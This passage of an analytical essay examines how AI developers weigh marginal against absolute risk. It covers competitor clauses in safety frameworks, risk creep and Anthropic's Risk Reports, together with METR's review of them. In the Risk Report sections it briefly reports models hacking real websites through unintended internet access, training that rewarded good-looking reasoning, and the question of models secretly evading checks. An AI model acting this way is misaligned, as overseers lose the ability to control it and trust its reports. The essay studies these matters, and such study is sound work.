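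The law has a similar idea. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a man who works at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two of them is enough to give him mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can say that he would have fallen ill even if it had protected him, but courts in some places would still hold all of them liable.

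Parfit's principle rules out the excuse that others pose the same risk, but it doesn't settle what a single developer should do. His test counts a careful developer as part of the harmful group because it would be dangerous on its own, even though the world is safer with it than without it. So belonging to the group can't be enough to make an act wrong. If the others will continue regardless, a developer that stops prevents very little harm and gives up whatever good it was doing.

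One developer's departure may change whether the others carry on. Suppose each of the three identical developers would accept up to 5 points of extra risk to stay in the race. While all three are racing, leaving removes only 2.88 points, so none of them leaves. But if one left, each of the other two would be adding 14.4 points and would prefer to leave as well. If one of those two left, the last would be adding 72 points and would also prefer to leave. The first departure could therefore end the race, although the usual calculation counts only the 2.88 points it removes directly. This works only if the others see the danger in the same way and respond to it. A developer that thinks its own AI is much safer than its rivals' would probably stay.

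### Measuring what a model adds

The best practical argument for judging a system by its marginal risk is that researchers can sometimes measure it. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate absolute risk, but researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another a search engine, then compare how far each group gets on a difficult task.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn such comparisons into estimates of harm in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For a cyberattack, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. They first estimate these numbers without AI, relying heavily on historical records. Then they ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could do particular tasks from a standard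 test. To check whether their reviewers were paying attention, they sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging but limited evidence because they tested only one person.

Suppose 20 gangs each attempt five attacks a year on hospitals, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. With a new model, 30 gangs would make eight attempts each and 3 per cent would succeed, raising the expected damage to $72 million. The model therefore adds $52 million compared with a world without AI. But if gangs could already use a rival's model that helped them nearly as much, and the expected damage were already $70 million, the new model would add only $2 million.

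Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A reader told only that a model "adds little risk" therefore can't tell whether it was compared with a world without modern AI or with one where similar models are already available.

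Some companies use both, for different purposes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline to decide when a model is dangerous. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it helps novices create known threats meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. OpenAI kept this comparison in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. For AI that speeds up AI research, the *Preparedness Framework* uses a later baseline, the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. These baselines stop a model from seeming harmless just because rivals have caught up. But the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI take rivals into account when it later decides how strong its safeguards have to be.

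A pre-AI baseline hardly helps in assessing one of the gravest dangers, that humans lose control of an AI. Murray and colleagues remark in passing that their method applies differently to such scenarios because they have no "baseline". Without AI this risk is zero, unlike the risk of criminals attacking hospitals, which existed before chatbots. The marginal risk on a pre-AI baseline is therefore the same as the absolute risk. A developer that wants to call its contribution to this danger marginal has to compare itself with other developers, and no historical record shows how often their systems escape and cause a catastrophe. The claim that marginal risk is easier to measure is therefore weakest for this danger.

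### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, openly or by implication, measured risk relative to competitors' models. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The companies' points of comparison varied widely. Amazon considered whether a model would help people more than other publicly available research and tools, which might include other models. Microsoft explicitly compared its models with those whose weights anyone can download. Meta placed a model at its "critical" level only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this test has the same gap as the excuse of the two killers. If two models could each guide a terrorist through the same attack, the attack could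 still happen if either one were missing, so neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues could not tell exactly how Meta applied the test.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they let competitors affect their safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time said that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. OpenAI argued that its own safeguards would achieve less if a rival's model had none. To relax them, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

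This considerably loosened OpenAI's earlier position. According to Fortune (2025), the company previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it would consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's condition about staying more protective offers some protection. If two developers both follow it, they can't take turns weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the one with weaker safeguards can never use the other's to justify weakening its own. But a third developer that hasn't made this promise can still lower the limit for both. If it blocks 60 per cent of dangerous requests, the condition permits the others to fall from 99 to 61 per cent, and if it later blocks only 30, to 31. Only the condition about overall risk would then stop them from weakening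 their safeguards that far.

The frameworks have changed since then, and Anthropic now builds its whole policy around the problem of competitors. Its previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic no longer promises to meet its full safety recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe, though it concedes that this has not yet happened. However, its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on marginal risk.

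Anthropic has also made a promise for the opposite situation, in which it has built or is about to build a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development as necessary. This fits the commenter's arithmetic, since a developer with no rivals has a marginal risk of 72 points, the same as its absolute risk, and can't cite competitors to excuse it. But companies seldom have clear evidence about what their competitors are about to build.

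Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes other developers' models into account when judging whether a risk is acceptable. For misuse, Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models. Google's example is that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. For models that could automate AI research, the framework mentions rivals' safeguards when discussing how to protect weights against theft, but not when discussing deployment. Matching the security that others apply to similar models can count as adequate. Treating the two dangers differently makes sense, because a terrorist can switch from one model to another, but a model that escapes human control is not harmless just because another might have escaped first.

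OpenAI's position is less settled. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used it to classify Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote the clause about rivals before it had a model at that level, and any new version will have to deal with a model that already exists.

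### Would the total really stay the same?

The companies' justification is sound if loosening their safeguards leaves total risk unchanged. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list some conditions for this. Malicious people must know about the rival's poorly protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no more from using two such models together than from using one.

Suppose 100 people a year ask a famous chatbot for help with a biological weapon and it refuses, but a less famous rival would help them all. If all 100 would find the rival, the famous chatbot's filter protects nobody. If 30 of them have never heard of the rival, or can't get it to run on their own computers, removing the filter would give 30 more people help. In that case, the rival's existence has reduced the filter's value by 70 per cent. The condition about using models together seems even less likely to hold,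 because models have different strengths. Someone might use one to plan an attack and another to solve a technical problem that the first can't.

Accidents usually don't have substitutes in this way. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, another chatbot's equally bad advice to someone else makes no difference to that user. When a second company weakens its protections, more people are exposed, and the harm grows roughly in proportion to their number. The companies' argument applies only to users who would otherwise have gone to the other chatbot.

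Risks from AI systems acting on their own may grow even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second could double the risk. Each model's marginal risk would then be nearly as large as its absolute risk, as with the two virus laboratories. Several escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of their separate risks. But if the models shared a flaw, the second would add less risk. Nobody knows which of these effects is more important.

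Even where the conditions hold, a company needs to know what its rival's model can do, how well the rival has protected it, and how far the company can loosen its own safeguards without increasing the overall risk. Companies struggle to determine what even their own models can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival may exaggerate what its model can do and keep some of its safeguards secret, so a company may overestimate the model and underestimate its protections. Both errors would encourage the company to loosen its own safeguards, and so would the money it would save. But a reputation for safety is also worth money, which gives companies some reason to keep their safeguards in place.

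### How small increases add up

In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the current through each of a thousand victims by too little for any victim to feel. By the end, every victim is in agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought all the torturers were acting wrongly.

A rule about marginal risk can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In another invented case, the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.1 per cent a year before modern AI. Under the rule, developers may release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth, and each model they release raises it by exactly that much.

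| Models released | Chance of an attack each year | Increase from the latest model | Compared with the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.11% | one tenth | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 0.21% | one tenth | 2.1 times |
| 16 | 0.46% | one tenth | 4.6 times |
| 25 | 1.08% | one tenth | 10.8 times |

Every release complies with the rule, but after 25 of them the total risk is more than ten times what it was. Five companies that each release two such models a year would reach that point in two and a half years. A rule that let total risk rise to no more than double its pre-AI level would block the eighth model.

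The first rule is also easy to evade. A company whose next model would raise the risk by 21 per cent could not release it directly. It could reach the same level of risk almost as quickly by first releasing a weaker version that raises the risk by 10 per cent. Once that increase is part of the baseline, the full model would also add only 10 per cent, so the rule would permit both releases.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, called this accumulation "risk creep" in a 2025 report. It also pointed out that an irresponsible developer can change the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. The change may be permanent if the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies.

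The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, advises developers to compare an open release with existing tools and models, since a model that only reproduces cheap and accessible abilities adds little risk. But it warns that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound, even if each looks acceptable. It recommends that developers periodically check whether the cumulative increase means they should change their threshold for release.

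The constant 10 per cent in the table is an assumption. Some models may lower the total risk, for instance by helping hospitals fix their software before criminals attack it. But a developer that only compares its model with last month's model would not notice whether the total was rising or falling.

### Which figure should count?

A company deciding whether to block questions about viruses has good reason to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk its own system adds, because it can't change what its rivals have already released. If terrorists can easily get the same answers elsewhere, a stricter filter would delay vaccine researchers without protecting anybody. A company that ignores those other sources may overestimate the filter's benefit and adopt it anyway.

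A fixed baseline has other weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company holding itself to the standards of 2023 might be unable to continue if less careful competitors did not do the same. AI companies belong to the Forum, so the second point partly serves their interests, but the careful developer in the three-developer example faces the same problem.

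However, few dangerous industries let a company defend itself by pointing to a worse competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. A principle in European transport does require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, but this sets a minimum for new systems and doesn't permit anyone to become less safe. People sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a common virus adds little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict rules enforced from outside.

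AI companies mostly apply the comparison to themselves, and each is part of the baseline that the others use. A company can correctly say that it doesn't control its rivals, and they can say the same about it. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, but what is unavoidable depends on who is deciding. In the commenter's model, one developer can remove 2.88 points by stopping. A government with authority over two of the three developers could remove 17.28 points by stopping both, and an agreement covering all three could remove the full 89.28. The smallest figure is right for a developer that can't influence the others, but a government would be wrong to use it.

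Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about what makes their models risky, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is difficult for companies acting separately because none of them controls the combined risk.

One solution would be for a government to limit the total risk and divide it among developers. If it decided that AI may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, ten developers could each have an allowance of about 1 in 100,000. An eleventh could join only if the others gave up some of theirs, so adding developers would no longer increase the total risk. A fair way of sharing risk would then be useful for deciding how large each allowance should be. But the government would also need to estimate each developer's absolute risk to within a few parts in a million, and current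 methods are far less precise than that.

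## How does a developer judge its deployed models as a whole?

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes estimates of its own absolute risk, mostly in words such as "low" rather than in numbers. The reports also include a risk-benefit determination, which is the company's conclusion on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is probably the closest any frontier developer has come to publishing a verdict on its whole deployment. Anthropic has made this determination twice, in February and August 2026.

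The rules for these reports are in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy page, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

### From a limit to a balance

Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not weigh risks against benefits. *Version 2.2* (2025) required safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels", so a model that might cure a disease could still fail. Apart from a clause about competitors, the standard was close to non-comparative. The present policy requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so the company now needs a baseline for comparison.

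When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it explained that it had been hard to tell whether a model had reached its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it expected to need later. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

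The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to understate its models' abilities, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could require expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company making subjective judgments with so much money at stake will be tempted to make the convenient ones, even if everyone involved is honest.

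Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset to see Anthropic move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were among those who disliked the change at first, but in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they describe how they became more favourable as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have left the promise in place and used the clause about competitors, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. But Anthropic could also have kept a limit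 and set it higher, at a level of risk that it thought no benefit could justify.

Williams and Freund still think a pause would have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They doubt that a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends deployment would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. If the underlying problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also argue that it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

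### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to describe in each Risk Report, for each threat, what its models can do and how it restrains them, and to estimate the absolute risk that remains. The company must then assess the overall risk and explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and if so why. The threats include known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, models that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research in sensitive fields.

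The company's specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether and how to proceed with development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

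More rules apply if Anthropic determines that systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry and defends its decision to continue partly by arguing from marginal risk. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what good continuing would do. It must also say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

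These are sensible places for extra checks, but Anthropic itself decides whether the risk across the industry is high, and in both reports so far it rated every threat "low" or "very low". It therefore still has an incentive to understate risk, though a weaker one, because a high rating now leads to a longer report and perhaps two more approvals, while under the old policy it could have forced a pause.

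### The February verdict

The February report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was mostly about Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Tests found no dangerous, consistent goals, and Anthropic monitors internal use |
| AI automates research in sensitive fields | Very low | The model was far from able to do all the work involved |
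| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters, checks on users with exemptions, and protection against theft |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model could not yet help well-resourced teams build them |

Anthropic assessed both the marginal risk and what it called the "absolute" risk of each threat. It defined absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. This differs from the risk remaining from Anthropic's own models. If those models had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten developers with identical models and practices would have a combined chance of about 1 per cent, assuming their risks were independent. The industry-wide figure is useful because it shows whether a company's practices would be safe if every developer adopted them.

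Anthropic counted only the benefits it contributes beyond those of the AI industry as a whole. Its baseline was a world in which it is no longer a frontier company and has therefore lost a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good. It concluded that its "continued AI development and deployment to date pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial work.

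Anthropic reached this conclusion with very little weighing of benefits against risks. It put no number on the benefits and used no common scale. It argued essentially that the risks were low, so the benefits did not have to be very large, and said that the discussion of benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. That is a reasonable way to treat a small risk, but "low" is a vague word for the chance of something that could kill millions of people.

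The baseline is vague too, because a company can leave the frontier in several ways. Rivals might overtake Anthropic, or it might stop training new models and keep selling the old ones, or it might close. The world has stronger competing models in the first case, while in the other two competitors might slow down because they have less to catch up with. Anthropic acknowledged that its work may speed up the whole industry, for example when others train their models on Claude's answers. It called such effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and treated them as a caveat to its low ratings. So it described the benefits of being at the frontier in detail but did not estimate what may be the largest indirect harm. Someone who thinks this harm is large could accept the rest of the report and still reject its verdict.

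Anthropic counted the full catastrophic risk of its models, including any part that would remain if rivals took its place, but counted only the benefits that rivals would not provide. This makes the test stricter than a consistent comparison would be. The test partly offsets this strictness by leaving out less extreme harms, such as frauds and lost jobs, which Anthropic addresses elsewhere. It also leaves out most of the ordinary usefulness that economists have tried to measure.

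### Benefits of a model and benefits of a company

The February report's examples of benefits depend on quite different things.

| Claimed benefit | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 scientists used Anthropic's research tools within 28 days | Models good enough for the work, though not necessarily the newest |
| Discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofits | Models worth using, and a decision about prices |
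| Methods for testing models and preventing misuse, which other developers can copy | Access to frontier models, including unreleased ones |
| Data on how AI affects jobs and elections | A large number of users |
| Advice to governments, and support for California's AI safety law SB 53 | The company's reputation, which rests partly on its models |

Only the first two benefits come from the models themselves, and most of that benefit would have remained if Anthropic had withheld Opus 4.6 and kept selling Opus 4.5. The rest come from the company. Anthropic argues that it has to be a competitive business to work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for one, and that governments listen to it more because it builds some of the most capable models. Both claims are plausible. An outside laboratory can invent a filter, but would find it harder to show that a large company can afford to run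 it on all its traffic.

A benefit of being at the frontier cannot justify every release separately. Suppose staying there is worth 100 units of good, and Anthropic could stay there by releasing either of two models. The 100 units might justify releasing one of them, but the second would need benefits of its own. A company that counted all its research and policy work in favour of each new model would be counting the same benefits repeatedly. The February determination is therefore a better argument for Anthropic continuing as a frontier developer than for any particular action it took as one.

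### A survey of sixteen people

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the risk from automated research was very low, but finds that Anthropic's evidence is not enough to show this.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of the company's entry-level researchers, so it could not automate AI research, and therefore could not automate research in other dangerous fields either. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to show the model's limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

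The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent, so sixteen answers of "unlikely" could hardly show that the risk was *very* low.

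Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that following up on only the alarming answers can bias a survey. The survey's wording may also have biased the answers, since the main question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

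METR also found gaps in the reasoning. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had assumed, without much argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, which METR thought was likely but wanted evidence for.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Those months of use came after Anthropic published its rating, so METR's agreement supports the rating but does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February.

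Anthropic's response was fairly cooperative. It gave METR unpublished material, including the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. Because METR also expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, it dropped one significant objection and one minor one from the updated review, but kept the other significant objections.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the review was published without redactions. The veto still matters because readers cannot tell whether a harsher review would have been published. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

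### What changed by August

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It raises the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which the February report called sabotage, to "low". Seven weeks earlier, on 25 June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected its published assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the summary rated this kind of risk "low" and a later section rated it "very low". The corrected version rates it "very low".

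The new report sets out the reasoning behind this rating more formally. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, undiscovered misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and undiscovered misalignment that would appear only in special circumstances. For each kind,

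expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic rates the chance of known misalignment as high because it has seen examples, but rates the other two factors as low. It rates the chance of undiscovered misalignment that affects nearly everything as very low, but is less confident that safeguards would help. It also counts the risks from unforeseen dangers and from people who deliberately corrupt a model, and argues that both are low.

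Most of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading the company's checks. Finding no evidence of serious misalignment is reassuring if that claim is true, but means very little if it is false. The LessWrong post welcomes the attempt at precision but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), is more critical of the claim that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its past records. It had also accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their rewards in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This may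 teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence about the model.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument pointed to a "very low" risk, and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. It is better to err toward the higher rating, but this means the published rating depends on judgment as well as on the formula.

### Numbers behind "low"

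The August report does contain some probabilities for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given hostile group attempts to build such a weapon, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases it.

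Multiplying the lowest figures gives a chance of 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the total would be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range that matches the lowest and highest estimates Anthropic mentions.

Anthropic also remarks that a 1 per cent annual chance of another Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars a year in expected damage. If that figure is $200 billion, one such pandemic costs $20 trillion, and a weapon ten times as bad would cost $200 trillion. The expected loss is then about $1 billion a year at the bottom of the range and $400 billion at the top. Only the part that Claude adds counts against Claude. If Claude added a tenth, its share would be $100 million a year at the bottom and $40 billion at the top, and its deployment could easily pass a cost-benefit test at the lower figure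 and fail at the higher one. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low, mainly because accidental releases seem likelier to him than Anthropic assumes.

The August report also weakens one of the grounds for the February verdict. The rating for known weapons relied partly on filters that block dangerous biology in real time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters were missing from contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people were involved. The contractors were there to give feedback on the models' answers, and it seems unlikely that many of them were building weapons. Anthropic was more worried that a mistake on this scale made other undiscovered gaps more likely, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern.

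The report's list of benefits had also grown to include the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal to let customers use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its opposition to a federal law that would override state AI laws. Several of these benefits came from holding something back, so they depend on Anthropic's conduct as well as its position at the frontier. The company again concluded that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz found some merit in the list, but replied "They would think that" and noted that Anthropic cannot be objective about itself.

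### The model that Anthropic kept

The August report covers an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company says it has no current plans to release the model. It explains that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 is one of these, but does not say that the model is too dangerous.

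Mowshowitz guesses at other reasons for keeping Model 2 internal. It might be too specialised for the public or too risky, or Anthropic might not want to spur its rivals on. By Anthropic's own account, it did not give up benefits to avoid a risk when it kept the model internal, so outsiders should not treat the decision as evidence of unusual caution.

Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month's normal progress. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

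Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, along with Mythos 5, for programming, agentic tasks, and generating data. The public gets no direct benefit from Model 2, so its value comes from speeding up Anthropic's research, which is also one of the dangers the report assesses. Someone could also steal the model. Mowshowitz says this would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic's security does not aim to keep out hackers working for governments.

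A verdict on the whole deployment can hide a bad decision about one model. Suppose Anthropic's other models bring 10 units of benefit and 4 of expected harm, and using Model 2 adds 1 unit of benefit and 2 of harm. With totals of 11 and 6, the deployment still passes the cost-benefit test, although the world would be better off if Anthropic's staff went back to Mythos 5. These numbers are invented, and Model 2 may well be worth using. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare using it with not using it. Anthropic's chief executive makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI does not have a fixed chance of ending in disaster, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to.

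### Who checks the verdict?

In these reports, Anthropic chose which threats to assess, which tests to rely on, what to compare itself with and how to weigh each consideration. It also has a lot of money at stake. By November 2026 it was preparing to go public, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. Williams and Freund wrote in March that, for the time being, Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework".

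The policy requires Anthropic to commission an outside review if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report omits such information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information, which is better than the terms METR had. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time. It did not request one in August, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

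Voluntary disclosure made some of this criticism possible. METR could criticise the survey because Anthropic had described it and shared the questions. We know about the missing filters because Anthropic reported them, and Mowshowitz thought slightly better of the company for admitting so many embarrassing mistakes. Developers that publish no verdict on their models avoid this kind of criticism, so it would be unfair to conclude from it that Anthropic is the most careless.

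METR's review did not cover the benefits or the final determination, where Anthropic's choice of baseline matters most. A reviewer could test that choice without secret information. Anthropic could state its conclusion separately for the case where rivals overtake it and the case where it decides to stop, and estimate how much it speeds up the industry in each. The verdict would be much harder to dismiss if the benefits justified the risks in both cases, and if they did in only one, readers would know which assumption to debate.

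## Is the world better with a given AI company in it?

Outsiders and employees have argued for years about whether the world is better with Anthropic in it, and no other AI company seems to have attracted such a detailed public argument. One reason is that the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 said they were putting safety first, which gave people a claim to check. Another is that many of the critics used to be supporters. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a trillion-dollar public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

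### Carlsmith's comparison

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes a careful but tentative case for Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He published it in November, just after leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and shortly before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to take certain good actions, such as publishing safety research on frontier models, demonstrating alarming behaviour, setting industry norms, supporting regulation and raising the alarm at the right time, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to take them. In his view, this good outweighs the harm from Anthropic's marginal contribution to the race between companies,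 to the earlier arrival of very powerful AI, and to risky development and deployment. He also imagined today's AI industry with and without the company and reported, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case." He was less sure of all this than he wanted to be.

Carlsmith reaches this verdict despite a very grim view of what Anthropic does. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He doesn't believe that medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else might build it anyway, so if nobody else would, his own premises would count against Anthropic.

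Carlsmith puts no numbers on either side, and most of the good actions that matter to him lie in the future. Some of them, such as calling for a pause, would cost Anthropic the most just when they were most needed. He recognizes this and says he is wary of any case for the company that relies on it making crippling commercial sacrifices.

Two of his footnotes weaken the imagined comparison. In one, he reminds readers to consider what Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably do safety research at universities, nonprofits or government institutes, so part of the good would happen anyway. Others would be making OpenAI's or Google's models more powerful.

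The other footnote concerns the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, which may encourage group-think and make people reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith counts this as a reason to think Anthropic might be net negative, and as a reason why imagining the current landscape without it might mislead. If we imagine today's industry with Anthropic removed, universities and institutes are still as short of people as they are now. But if Anthropic had never hired those researchers, the rest of the field might be much stronger. Carlsmith's feeling about the no-Anthropic case may therefore be about a world that would never have existed.

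### Did the founders start the race?

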